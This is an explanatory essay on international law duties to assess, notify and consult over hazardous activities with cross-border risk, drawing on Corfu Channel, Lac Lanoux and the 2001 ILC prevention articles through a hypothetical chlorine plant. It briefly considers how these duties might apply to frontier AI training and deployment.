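# Duties of Prior Assessment, Notification and Consultation for Hazardous Activities with Cross-Border Risk

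## Background: sovereignty, cross-border harm and prior duties

Before a state decides to carry out or permit a hazardous activity that could cause harm in other states, international law requires it to assess the risk, notify those states and consult them in good faith. Those states generally cannot veto the activity. Governments and courts developed these duties mainly through disputes over rivers, factories and power stations, and similar questions now arise over artificial intelligence.

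The underlying problem is that one state decides whether to allow a hazardous activity while others bear part of the risk. Suppose a company wants to build a chlorine plant three kilometres inside state A, and the wind usually blows towards a town of 30,000 people just over the border in state B. A gets the jobs, tax revenue and chlorine, while B bears part of the danger and has no say under A's planning law. Even well-meaning officials in A may give too little weight to the town's safety, because the people who can vote them out live upwind of the plant. A is called the state of origin, B is the affected state, and a leak that injured people in the town would be transboundary harm. The duties concern a risk of significant harm, meaning harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial.

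### Freedom to act and freedom from harm

State A can argue that the plant is a domestic matter, since neighbouring states ordinarily have no right to review its building permits. State B can answer that its own territory is equally sovereign, and that a chlorine cloud intrudes on it whoever owns the factory. Both arguments start from sovereignty, so neither state can win simply by invoking it. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) traces the idea that territorial sovereignty carries an obligation to protect the rights of other states back to Max Huber, the arbitrator in the Island of Palmas case of 1928.

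When Robert Quentin-Baxter began work on cross-border harm for the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies and develops international law, he found "no simple formula" for reconciling one state's freedom of action with another's freedom from harm (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). He did find one constant in state practice: the state where a danger arises owes other states a duty to contain it, if possible on terms agreed with them.

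The no-harm rule is the settled part of the law. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, published by the United Nations, the International Court of Justice traced the rule to the Trail Smelter award of 1941, which concerned fumes drifting from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, at least where the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, adopted by a conference of the United Nations (1972), states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas outside any state's jurisdiction. Principle 2 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration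 on Environment and Development* (1992) repeats this almost word for word.

The rule forbids the damage, but it is of limited use to B while the plant is still being planned. B wants to know about the tanks, and to argue about them, before A's regulator signs the licence.

### The duty to warn in Corfu Channel

An early duty to inform came from the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers entered the North Corfu Strait through a channel in Albanian waters that minesweepers had already cleared and checked. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Forty-five officers and sailors died and 42 were wounded, according to the case summary.

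Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines or connived with Yugoslavia to lay them. The court found neither claim proven, and the minelayers remain unknown. Albania's responsibility therefore depended on whether it had known about the minefield. The judges refused to presume knowledge merely because Albania controlled the waters. However, they accepted that exclusive control prevents a victim from obtaining direct proof, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences". Several facts strongly suggested that Albania had known. It was watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. When the court's experts ran a blacked-out motor ship past the lookout post on a moonless night, observers there saw and heard it clearly.

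The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) held that Albania, because it knew of the minefield, had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships of the immediate danger. The court based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and the principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. It accepted that a general notice might have been impossible if someone had laid the mines only the night before. But a lookout reported the ships at about 13:00 and the first mine exploded at about 14:53, which left nearly two hours to warn the ships, and Albania gave no warning. The court called its failures to act "grave omissions" and held it responsible by eleven votes to five.

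Corfu Channel helps B up to a point. It shows that a state can owe a warning about a danger it did not create, depending on what it knew and what it still had time to do. But the mines in that case had already been laid, so it does not establish that a state must investigate the risks of an activity it is only planning, or discuss the plan with anyone. The duty to warn also met little opposition, because Albania's own counsel conceded that Albania would have been responsible if it had known about the mines in time to warn the ships.

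The judgment also limits what an endangered state may do to protect itself. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's clearly stated wishes. The court unanimously found that this violated Albanian sovereignty, despite Albania's own failings. By the same reasoning, B could not send its own inspectors across the border to check A's valves without A's consent.

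### From warning to prior notice: the Rio principles

The Stockholm drafters considered a principle on prior information in 1972. According to Handl's *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)* (2012), Brazil objected, and the working group removed the principle and referred the matter to the General Assembly. The Assembly affirmed such a duty later that year, though only by implication. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states concluded a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and Pemmaraju treats the broader notice provision adopted at Rio as part of the same development.

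Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration calls for an environmental impact assessment, "as a national instrument", of any proposed activity that is likely to have a significant adverse impact and needs a decision from a competent national authority. Principle 19 requires states to give potentially affected states prior and timely notification and relevant information about activities that may have a significant adverse effect across a border, and to consult them early and in good faith. Principle 18 covers emergencies separately and is closer to the duty to warn in Corfu Channel.

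Principle 17 applies where harm is "likely", while principle 19 applies where an activity "may" cause it. A modern chlorine plant will probably never have a catastrophic leak, so on a literal reading A might have to notify B of the plant without having to assess its impact. Principle 17 also presupposes that the activity needs a permit. If A lets companies build chlorine plants without one, there is no official decision for the assessment to inform. Neither principle sets a deadline for B's reply or requires A to wait while B studies the information, and neither gives B a veto, which the arbitrators in the Lac Lanoux case had already refused in 1957.

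### What makes a rule binding

Neither declaration is a treaty, which would bind the states that joined it. Customary international law binds states generally, without any signature, once they consistently follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). Declarations are formally non-binding, but they can be evidence of that belief, and the International Court of Justice has used them as such.

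Handl thinks one could still question in 1992 whether principles 17 to 19 reflected custom, but that such doubts would now be misplaced. The judges were somewhat more guarded in the climate opinion. They treated risk assessment as a general requirement, but wrote that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult. That duty exists where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and where notice and consultation are necessary to work out how to prevent it. The second condition is not in principle 19, and it allows A to argue that its engineers can design the safeguards without B's help. This argument is probably weak in most cases, since A's engineers are unlikely to know where B's schools and hospitals are.

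Court rulings also differ in force. A judgment binds only the states in the case, and the court can hear a dispute only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. The court decided Corfu Channel under a special agreement between Britain and Albania. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body or agency. It does not bind any state, but governments and other courts give it great weight as a statement of existing law.

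### Due diligence

Courts have read the responsibility to ensure that no damage occurs as a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee against all harm. A state meets this duty by using all means reasonably available to it, even if harm follows. Diligence includes regulating private operators and enforcing the rules against them, so A cannot excuse itself on the ground that the plant is private. If A licenses the plant to current standards, inspects it and acts on what the inspectors find, a leak may involve no breach, but A is very likely in breach if the leak follows warnings from inspectors that it ignored.

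The diligence required of a state depends on the case. In the climate opinion, the court tied the standard to the combined probability and seriousness of the possible harm, scientific knowledge, international standards and the state's own capabilities. A rich state with an experienced regulator owes more diligence than a poor one. Ignorance does not excuse a state, because it must actively seek the information it needs to judge the risk, within its means, and must not disregard plausible signs of danger merely because the science is uncertain.

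The concept of due diligence is still rather unsettled. Ridings points out that the court called the standard for climate harm "stringent" without explaining what this demands beyond an ordinary standard. She also finds that due diligence is sometimes a free-standing duty, as in Corfu Channel, and sometimes the measure of compliance with another duty. The International Law Commission has taken up the topic with Ridings as its rapporteur, and debated her first report in 2026. In that debate, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, proposed treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation; the prevention principle as its environmental version, which includes impact assessment and the threshold of significant harm; and due diligence as the test of whether a state has complied. This is one member's proposal, and Oyarzábal acknowledged that several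 states had argued for a wider concept that extends beyond the environment.

How far this duty reaches matters for any technology that can cause harm without physical pollution. Cyberspace is the most developed example. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a voluntary 2015 norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A UN expert group added in 2021 that a state counts as knowing of such an act if it is aware of it or has received notice in good faith, and that it need not monitor all traffic in its territory. Governments still disagree on whether any of this binds them.

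### Procedural and substantive duties

A has a substantive duty to prevent the leak, and procedural duties to assess the plant and to notify and consult B. It can breach either kind without breaching the other. For example, A might tell B everything and then run the plant recklessly, or build a safe plant in secret. The International Court of Justice sees a functional link between the two kinds, because the procedural duties are meant to make prevention effective, but holds that a state must answer for each separately.

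If A kept silent about a plant that never leaks, B's loss is less obvious. Quentin-Baxter's outline of the early 1980s would have given B no right of action for a procedural failure alone. His successor, Julio Barboza, removed the sentence saying so but still allowed redress only where the failure caused harm. Under that approach, B could complain about the missing notice only after the gas had reached the town, when the notice would have lost most of its value. Separate responsibility for failing to notify is therefore the better rule, even if the only remedy is sometimes a court's declaration that A broke the law.

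The procedure has seven steps: screen for risk, assess, notify, wait, consult, decide, and keep exchanging information. A's regulator first decides whether the chlorine plant poses a risk of significant harm to B. If it decides that the plant does not, B may never hear of the project. The court has said that the existence of such a risk "should be determined objectively", but A makes the first determination, and B can challenge it only if B learns of it. If the regulator finds a risk, A studies how a gas cloud would travel and whom it would reach. Customary law leaves the content of the study largely to A's own law, so B cannot insist that A use a particular wind model.

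A then sends B the findings and the data behind them, and waits for a reply. The Rio Declaration does not require A to wait. That requirement comes from particular treaties and, in non-binding form, from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention. During consultation, B might ask for smaller tanks, a direct alarm line to its fire service or a different site. A must consider these requests in good faith but may still license the plant over B's objection. Once the plant is running, A shares monitoring results and tells B about any change in the risk. If a tank fails, A must warn B and, like Albania's lookouts, may have very little time to do so.

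### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A training run is the computation that produces a model, the weights are the stored numbers that make it up, and deployment is its release for use. The question of prior duties arises because a company can train and deploy a model under one government's jurisdiction while people elsewhere bear some of the risk, for instance when someone uses the model to attack their hospitals' computers. That government could assess the risk and notify other states before a large training run, before deployment, and before a developer publishes the weights, after which nobody can reliably recall the copies. The comparison with the chlorine plant is loose, however, because a model may put every state at risk, not only those downwind, and the notifying government may know much less about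 the risk than the company that trained the model.

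## The Lac Lanoux arbitration

For forty years France and Spain argued about whether France could divert the water of a mountain lake without Spain's agreement. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) refused Spain a veto but required France to give real weight to Spanish interests, both in the talks and in the scheme it finally chose. The award is a slightly awkward precedent for a case like the chlorine plant, because by the time the dispute reached the arbitrators, the French scheme posed very little danger to anyone in Spain.

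### The lake and the diversion

Lake Lanoux lies entirely in France, more than 2,100 metres up in the Pyrenees. It drains into the Carol river, which flows for about 25 kilometres through France, enters Spain at Puigcerdá and eventually reaches the Mediterranean through the Ebro. The lake supplied about a quarter of the Carol's water. According to a note in one edition of the Arbitral Tribunal's award, 18,000 Spanish farmers used the river.

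The lake sits high above the neighbouring valleys, so it attracted hydroelectric engineers. Electricité de France, the state power company, proposed to dam it and increase its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres. The stored water would drop through turbines into the Ariège, a river that drains to the Atlantic. A tunnel about five kilometres long would carry an equal volume from the Ariège to the Carol, reaching it inside France and upstream of the canal that serves Puigcerdá.

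To calculate how much water it had to return, the company would measure the change in the lake's volume, in principle every week, add what had gone through the turbines and subtract what it had pumped back up. For example, if the lake gained 200,000 cubic metres in a week while 300,000 went through the turbines and 100,000 were pumped back, the natural inflow was 400,000, and the company would return that amount. If the tunnel failed, valves would release water from the lake down its old course. Spanish farmers would receive as much water as before, but they would depend on French operators to send it.

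### Forty years of talks

According to Sandonato de León (2008), in *L'affaire relatif à l'utilisation des eaux du lac Lanoux*, an irrigation scheme of 1858 drew protests from Spain and from French water users, and France dropped it. In 1917 French officials planned to send the lake's water to the Atlantic and return none of it. Spain asked for notice and for an agreement before any work began. France promised notice, and in February 1920 its foreign ministry told the Spanish ambassador that only an agreement with Spain could finally settle the matter. The governments then disagreed about what a joint commission should do. France wanted it only to check the complaints of Spanish water users, while Spain wanted it to examine the whole scheme. War eventually stopped the talks.

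Talks resumed in 1949, when France and Spain set up a commission of engineers and agreed to leave things as they were "until the Governments shall have decided otherwise by common accord". The engineers met that August and achieved nothing. In 1953 France notified Spain of a plan to return only as much water as Spanish users actually needed and to pay compensation. In January 1954 it offered instead to return all the diverted water, as the power company had proposed in 1950. By the end of 1955 it had added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres a year, a joint supervisory commission, and access to the works for a Spanish consular official.

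In March 1956 France offered to time the return of the water to suit Spanish irrigation and to keep a reserve for very dry years. The head of the Spanish delegation answered that Spain could not accept any diversion of the lake from its natural course, so discussing volumes was pointless. Spain had a counter-project that would keep the water in the Carol basin and, by its account, differed from the French plan in energy output by only ten per cent. France rejected it, announced that it was resuming its freedom of action, and restarted construction on 3 April.

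### The treaty and Spain's case

In November 1956 the two governments took the dispute to arbitration under a general arbitration treaty of 1929. They asked the arbitrators whether France would breach the Treaty of Bayonne of 1866, or its Additional Act, by carrying out the scheme without Spain's prior agreement. Sture Petrén, a Swedish ambassador, presided over the tribunal. The other members were a former president of the Swiss federal court and three professors, from Madrid, Paris and Louvain. The tribunal began work in January 1957 and gave its award on 16 November.

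The treaty fixed part of the frontier, and the Additional Act dealt with practical matters such as pasture and water. Article 8 of the Act gives each state sovereignty over the waters in its territory, except as the two governments agree otherwise. Article 11 covers works that might change the course or volume of a river that people across the border use. It does not mention consent, but it requires the state planning the works to notify the authorities on the other side in advance, so that those people can lodge claims and both sides can safeguard their interests.

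Spain argued that the duty to give notice implied a requirement of consent, because notice was meant to protect the neighbour's interests and the duty therefore could not end once notice was received. It also claimed that custom required agreement before any substantial change to a shared river, citing water treaties, decisions of federal courts in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, and more than thirty legal writers.

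Spain's underlying worry was that France would gain control over part of the Carol's flow, which had always been natural. Under the scheme, that part would depend on France choosing to send it, and a French government that fell out with Madrid could stop. The arbitrators were not persuaded. They reasoned that water is interchangeable, so an equal volume of similar water met the same human needs. The treaty made the two states equal in law but did not guarantee them equal physical power. France had pledged to return the water, and the law does not presume bad faith. Cutting off the supply would also have hurt French farmers on the Carol and exposed France to reprisals along the whole border.

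### Why a duty to agree amounts to a veto

The arbitrators treated territorial sovereignty as a presumption that gives way to any international obligation, provided the obligation is shown to exist. They reasoned that under Spain's proposed obligation, if the two states could not agree, France would lose its power to build on its own territory because of another state's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". This amounted to a right of veto. Such arrangements exist, for instance where two states govern a territory jointly, but they are exceptional and restrict sovereignty so severely that the arbitrators would accept one only on "clear and convincing evidence".

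The arbitrators did not find that evidence in the treaty. A state cannot obtain its neighbour's agreement to a project without first giving notice of it, so a treaty meant to require agreement would hardly have mentioned only notice. Custom did not support Spain either. The first draft of a 1923 convention on hydroelectric development had made agreement between the states compulsory, but the negotiators rejected it and required only joint study of projects. The French note of 1920 concerned works that largely diverted water without returning it. The arbitrators were also unwilling to hold a government to isolated phrases from a long negotiation, in which each side softens its position to get something in return.

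The arbitrators rejected a consent rule partly because Spain might abuse it, although they refused to presume that France would abuse its control of the water. The two risks differ because France would break the treaty by cutting off the water, and Spain could then take it to arbitration. An arbitrary Spanish refusal would break no rule if Spain had a right to refuse consent. The argument is weaker against a duty not to withhold consent unreasonably, which Spain did not ask for, because a tribunal could then overrule a bad refusal.

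Spain also relied on the 1949 promise to leave things as they were. The arbitrators held that a state must stop work during a dispute only if it has undertaken to do so, although a state that carries on risks a tribunal later finding it in breach. The 1949 promise was such an undertaking, but it was tied to the commission of engineers and ended when that commission failed. If it had lasted until the two governments agreed, Spain would in effect have had a veto. A duty not to authorise or start works during talks, known as a standstill, therefore needs its own legal basis, which some later river treaties provide by setting fixed waiting periods.

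### What France owed Spain

France had argued that article 11 did not cover a scheme that returned all the diverted water, because nothing would change on Spanish soil. The arbitrators rejected this argument and held that a state that wants to build cannot decide alone whether its works might affect a neighbour. The neighbour is "the sole judge of its interests" and can insist on notice if it has received none. This point did not affect the result, because France had given notice. It would matter if a government gave its neighbour no notice of a chlorine plant near the border because it was sure the plant was safe.

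After notice came consultation. The Arbitral Tribunal held that France could not simply collect Spanish complaints and file them. Good faith required it to consider every interest that the works might affect, even one that no legal right protected, to satisfy those interests as far as it could while still pursuing its own, and to show a genuine concern to reconcile the two. The arbitrators also gave examples of conduct that could attract sanctions, without specifying what the sanctions would be:

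- breaking off the discussions without justification
- abnormal delay
- disregard of procedures that the states had agreed
- systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals or interests

These standards bind both states, so an affected state that delays the talks for years in the hope that the project will be abandoned also acts in bad faith.

Besides negotiating, France had to give Spanish interests a reasonable place in the scheme itself, and this duty would have remained even if Spain's intransigence had ended the talks. This requirement probably matters more than the list of examples, because a government can negotiate politely and at length without changing its plans. The arbitrators also treated the course of the talks as evidence about the scheme, and found that France had complied because it had repeatedly improved its offer.

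Still, the standard left France a lot of freedom. "France is entitled to exercise her rights; she cannot ignore Spanish interests," the arbitrators wrote, and they criticised Spain for putting rights and interests on the same level. France did not have to involve Spain in designing the project. It had to examine Spain's counter-proposals but could prefer its own plan if that plan took reasonable account of Spanish interests. At one meeting the French delegation had compared three schemes. France insisted on the one that suited it best, although Spain was willing to accept either of the others. The arbitrators saw nothing wrong with this. In practice, an affected state can expect better terms within its neighbour's chosen project but has much less chance of getting a different one.

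### The scheme after the award

France had largely finished the works by the date of the award but had not yet diverted any water. In July 1958 the two governments signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, which made the French offers binding. France must return as much water as it diverts, and at least 20 million cubic metres a year. The agreement also sets up a commission of three French and three Spanish members, and allows a Spanish official based in Toulouse to enter the installations at any time. France must stop any breach of the delivery terms and compensate for damage where necessary. Disputes go to arbitration under the 1929 treaty.

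At first the power company had to return each week's diverted water at a steady rate during the following week. In 1970 the governments adopted a change that the joint commission had proposed in 1965. The company now returns as much water each year as it diverts. It starts deliveries in May and may not slow them in July or August. This arrangement is close to the offer that Spain refused to discuss in March 1956.

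### Pollution and abnormal risk

One passage of the award leaves some doubt about whether the arbitrators would have refused Spain a veto if the lake had stood above a Spanish town and the dam had been likely to burst. After finding that Spanish users would lose no water, they said Spain could have claimed a violation of its rights by arguing that the works would pollute the Carol, or that the returned water would have a harmful temperature or chemical composition. Spain had not argued this. It did mention negligence at the gates and blockage of the tunnel, but it never suggested that the works were riskier than similar ones all over the world. Nor had it clearly asserted an "abnormal risk in neighbourly relations or in the utilization of the waters". The arbitrators also had no lasting loss to consider, because an accident would interrupt the return of water only occasionally.

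On a narrow reading, the refusal of a veto covers only works of this ordinary kind. This fits France's pleadings, in which it denied any duty to obtain another state's consent "if the interests of the latter State do not suffer serious prejudice". The arbitrators also set aside a possible rule against seriously harming a downstream state, because France would not alter the Carol in Spain, and they discounted the French note of 1920 because it concerned more damaging works. On this reading, they never decided whether a state needs consent for an ultrahazardous activity, one that will probably never go wrong but would be catastrophic if it did.

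On the broader reading, no project requires consent unless a treaty or custom clearly requires it. The passage on abnormal risk appears in the part of the award about Spain's existing rights to water, and the separate discussion of prior agreement does not repeat it. The arbitrators said that pollution would have let Spain claim that France had violated its rights, but they did not say that France would then have needed permission. Their argument against a veto also applies to dangerous works, because a neighbour can oppose a nuclear plant arbitrarily too. They also observed that technology was giving states ever more powerful means of harming one another, and that states did not so far need authorisation from those they might threaten. That remark was about deliberate misuse, however, so it is weaker evidence about accidents.

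Later law favours the broader reading. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) expressly include ultrahazardous activities, and the commentary denies affected states a veto, with no exception for such activities. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that under current agreements neighbouring states cannot veto nuclear plants they do not want. Austria opposed the Czech plant at Temelín for ten years, and some politicians threatened to block Czech entry to the European Union until the Czechs tightened safety. They would hardly have needed this political leverage if the law had given Austria a veto. Some treaties do require consent, for instance to imports of hazardous waste, but these are express rules of the kind the arbitrators said a state would have to show.

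The broader reading is therefore the better statement of the law today, although the award alone does not establish it. That reading does not make every dangerous project lawful. An affected state can still claim that a project is so risky that permitting it breaches the duty to prevent harm, and a tribunal that agreed could order the project stopped. Judges would then make the decision instead of the affected state's government. Spain could have brought such a claim because the 1929 treaty gave it access to a tribunal, but many affected states have no comparable treaty with their neighbour.

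## The 2001 prevention articles

The Lac Lanoux arbitrators decided one dispute under one frontier treaty. In 2001 the International Law Commission completed nineteen articles that apply similar duties to hazardous activities of almost any kind. The articles turn the arbitrators' rather loose duty to take a neighbour's interests seriously into a procedure with a permit, an assessment, a waiting period and a list of factors to weigh. Like the arbitrators' decision, they give the neighbouring state no veto over the activity.

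### Why the Commission separated prevention from liability

From 1955 the Commission worked on the responsibility of states for breaking international law. Pemmaraju recounts that this work left out lawful activities, such as nuclear power, that can injure people abroad even when everyone takes due care. In 1978 the Commission therefore opened a separate project on liability for the consequences of acts that international law does not prohibit. Quentin-Baxter, who led it first, mainly wanted to help states regulate dangerous activities without banning them. He considered who pays after an accident important but secondary.

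That question delayed the rest. Barboza, his successor, at first wanted the state of origin to pay for harm even if it had done nothing wrong, but critics objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s he proposed that the state should be liable only for failing to exercise due diligence, while the operator paid for the harm regardless of fault. Developing countries also feared being held liable for risks that only a foreign parent company understood, because a company based in the United States had controlled the plant behind the gas disaster in Bhopal, India. Barboza suggested presuming that a state knew of such risks unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not reassure them.

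Work on prevention went more smoothly, so in 1992 the International Law Commission decided to finish that part first. A working group's 1996 draft still combined the two subjects and included the principle that victims should not bear the entire loss. The next year the Commission separated the subjects again and made Pemmaraju its rapporteur. It adopted seventeen articles on prevention at first reading in August 1998 and the final nineteen in 2001. Its principles on allocating loss followed in 2006.

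The separation made the articles possible, but as a result they cover what A must do before a chlorine leak and contain very little about who should pay after one. The project's origin also explains why the articles cover only activities "not prohibited by international law". If A fails to notify B, it has broken a duty, but the chlorine plant itself does not become illegal.

### Legal status

The Commission wrote the articles as a framework convention, with a preamble that opens with "The States Parties", and recommended that states adopt them. The General Assembly took note of them. In 2007 it annexed them to a resolution, commended them to governments and asked for views on what to do next, including whether to negotiate a convention. It returned to the subject in 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2019 without deciding.

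The Assembly's latest decision on the articles, which United Nations library records list as resolution 77/106, dates from 2022. The Sixth Committee, the Assembly's forum for legal questions, approved the text without a vote. The text appears in the committee's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022). The resolution "commends once again" the articles, invites more comments on a possible convention, and puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the session that opens in 2027.

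Governments disagree about whether a treaty would help. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*, Egypt asked in the 2022 debate for a binding convention that would also cover compensation, and Micronesia was open to one. Türkiye preferred guidance that left states some flexibility. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw little to gain from a convention because courts and governments already relied on the articles.

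New Zealand's argument works better for the general duties than for the details. A court can find that custom requires assessment and notice, but it would struggle to find that states generally wait six months for a reply because they believe the law requires it. A convention could make such details binding, although one that few states ratified might make the articles look weaker than they do now. For now, an article saying that a state "shall" do something binds that state only if custom or a treaty imposes the same duty.

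### Which risks count

The duties apply to activities that carry a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". Under article 2(a), that phrase includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) explains risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and magnitude, following a 1990 code of conduct on accidental water pollution. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not count, because otherwise a state would have to notify its neighbour of almost everything it licensed near the border.

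Suppose a dye works on a river in A has a 60 per cent chance each year of a spill that would cost farmers and fishermen in B €1 million, and the chlorine plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a tank rupture that would kill 3,000 people in the town across the border. If officials value each life at €10 million, the rupture would cost €30 billion. Multiplying probability by damage gives the same average loss for both plants, €600,000 a year, and both fall within article 2(a).

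If the dye works builds a basin that catches nearly every spill, the chance of harm in B drops to 1 in 50,000, the same as for the chlorine plant. But the average loss from the dye works is then only €20 a year, and A no longer has to notify B. The table adds two harder cases.

| Activity | Yearly chance of accident | Damage in B | Average yearly loss | Within article 2(a)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
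| Dye works | 60% | €1 million | €600,000 | Yes |
| Chlorine plant | 1 in 50,000 | €30 billion | €600,000 | Yes |
| Dye works with basin | 1 in 50,000 | €1 million | €20 | No |
| Pesticide warehouse | 1 in 50,000 | €100 million | €2,000 | Unclear |
| Chlorine plant with buried tanks | 1 in 10 billion | €30 billion | €3 | Unclear |

A fire at the pesticide warehouse is unlikely, and although it would kill ten people in B, it would probably not be disastrous. The International Law Commission chose the word "includes" to show that the definition covers a spectrum of risks, but it gave no figure at which a risk on that spectrum becomes significant. It also did not define "disastrous" precisely.

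The buried tanks raise a different problem because the Commission excluded a very low probability of significant harm but did not address a very low probability of disastrous harm. If any chance of disaster counts, A must notify B of the tanks. If the combined effect of probability and harm must reach a certain level, as the Commission also wrote, A probably need not. The second reading fits better with the Commission's wish not to burden virtually every activity. Still, nothing in the articles requires the combined effect to be calculated by simply multiplying probability by harm. B could reasonably regard one accident that kills 3,000 people as worse than 3,000 accidents that kill one person each, because the single accident would also destroy the town.

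The answer also depends on the period and the number of plants. A yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 becomes about 1 in 1,250 over forty years, and about 1 in 125 if A allows ten such plants along the border. A could make each risk look small by assessing one plant and one year at a time.

A and B may also estimate the risk differently. A's engineers might honestly arrive at 1 in 50,000 and B's at 1 in 2,000, since there is little data on accidents this rare. The Commission uses an objective test, based on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. An honest underestimate therefore does not take the plant outside the articles, but A and B may disagree about what such an observer would have concluded. Whether the articles cover an activity can also change over time. In the Commission's example, the duties begin to apply when an earthquake makes a perfectly safe reservoir dangerous.

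### The procedure

All the steps serve article 3, which requires A to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other states or, failing that, to minimize the risk. The International Law Commission expects the care of a good government, and much more of it for ultrahazardous activities than for ordinary ones. It cites the *Alabama* arbitration over Britain's failure to stop the building of warships for the Confederacy. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal objected that a state must also amend its laws when they are insufficient. A therefore cannot defend a badly designed chlorine plant merely by showing that its own safety code allowed it.

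Article 6 obliges A to require a permit for any activity that carries the relevant risk, whereas the Rio Declaration presupposes a permit without requiring one. A must also require a permit for major changes, such as extra production capacity, and for any change that would make a harmless activity risky. It must review the permits of existing plants, although it may give operators time to adjust and may decide whether the plants keep running in the meantime. If an operator breaks the terms of its permit, A must respond, if necessary by withdrawing the permit.

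Under article 7, A must base the permit decision on an assessment of the harm the plant could cause abroad. The company usually carries out the assessment. The Commission presumes that A will name an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. National law determines most of the assessment's content, but it must cover the gas cloud's effects on people, property and the environment in B.

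If the assessment shows a risk, article 8 requires A to notify B in good time and send the assessment and the available technical information behind it. B should get both the raw data and A's analysis, so that B's engineers can check how A arrived at 1 in 50,000. A does not have to commission new studies for B, but it must pass on data that become available later. Under article 14, A may withhold security and industrial secrets. If A discovers only after licensing the plant that the gas could reach a third country, it must notify that country within a reasonable time.

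A must wait up to six months for B's reply before deciding on the permit. This is an express standstill, which the Lac Lanoux arbitrators had not found in custom. It ends when B replies, so if B answers after three weeks and asks for talks, no article expressly bars A from licensing the plant while the talks continue. But Article 9 assumes that A decides after consultations have failed, and issuing a licence during the talks would make it harder for A to show good faith. B can therefore argue for a longer wait, though its argument is less certain than it would be with a fixed deadline.

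Either state can ask for consultations under article 9 to find preventive measures that both accept, and they must agree at the outset on a reasonable time frame. B may also ask for talks simply to clarify the notification. The Commission takes its standard of good faith from the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, in which the International Court of Justice held that talks are not meaningful when either side insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". A would fall short of this standard if it sent officials with no authority to change the tanks, as would B if its only proposal was to cancel the plant.

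Article 11 applies when State A has not notified State B of an activity, such as a plant that B learns about from a newspaper. If B has reasonable grounds to believe that the plant may put it at risk, it can ask A to notify it and must document its reasons. A then takes what the International Law Commission calls a "second look". If A still sees no significant risk, it must give documented reasons and, if B is not satisfied, consult promptly. During those consultations, B can ask A to take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

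The Commission requires more than a vague fear from B because the activity could be suspended. This is understandable but awkward, since A and the company hold most of the information B needs. B might still be able to rely on a planning application, satellite images or the record of similar plants. Oddly, the article also lets a state that A failed to notify ask for a suspension during consultations, but gives a properly notified state no express right to one after it has replied.

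The duties continue after the plant opens. Article 12 requires both states to exchange, in good time, any information that would help prevent harm, so B should tell A if it builds a school close to the border. The exchange may have to continue after the activity ends, for example if a nuclear plant leaves waste behind. The articles do not set a reporting schedule. Separate provisions require A to inform the public likely to be affected, prepare emergency plans and warn B of an emergency without delay.

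### Why the Commission refused a veto

The International Law Commission gave equal weight to the fact that the activities are lawful and normally matter to the economic development of the state of origin, and to the unfairness of letting that state proceed without consulting its neighbours. It therefore gave affected states a right to help design the safeguards, and sometimes to help apply them, but no right to stop the project.

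This fits the policy behind the 1996 draft. As Pemmaraju describes it, agreed rules should make it easier to carry out activities that mostly benefit society, even if they have adverse effects. A veto could block such activities whenever a neighbour was unwilling to bear any risk.

The International Law Commission was also concerned that an affected state might stall consultations in bad faith, and cited the Lac Lanoux award on this point. Like the arbitrators in that case, it thought a duty to reach agreement would in effect give the affected state a veto. The articles therefore allow the state of origin to go ahead with the activity if consultations fail.

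This argument shows that B should not decide alone, but it does not justify letting A decide, as the Commission did in the articles, because A also has an obvious interest in the outcome. A neutral body could decide instead. The Commission took only a small step in that direction with article 19. If the two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand a fact-finding commission, with one member from each side and a chair from neither. The states must consider its findings in good faith but need not follow them. According to Pemmaraju, many members of the Commission opposed any compulsory system of settlement. Even without binding force, a neutral finding on whether the risk is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 2,000 could resolve much of the chlorine dispute.

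### The six factors applied to the chlorine plant

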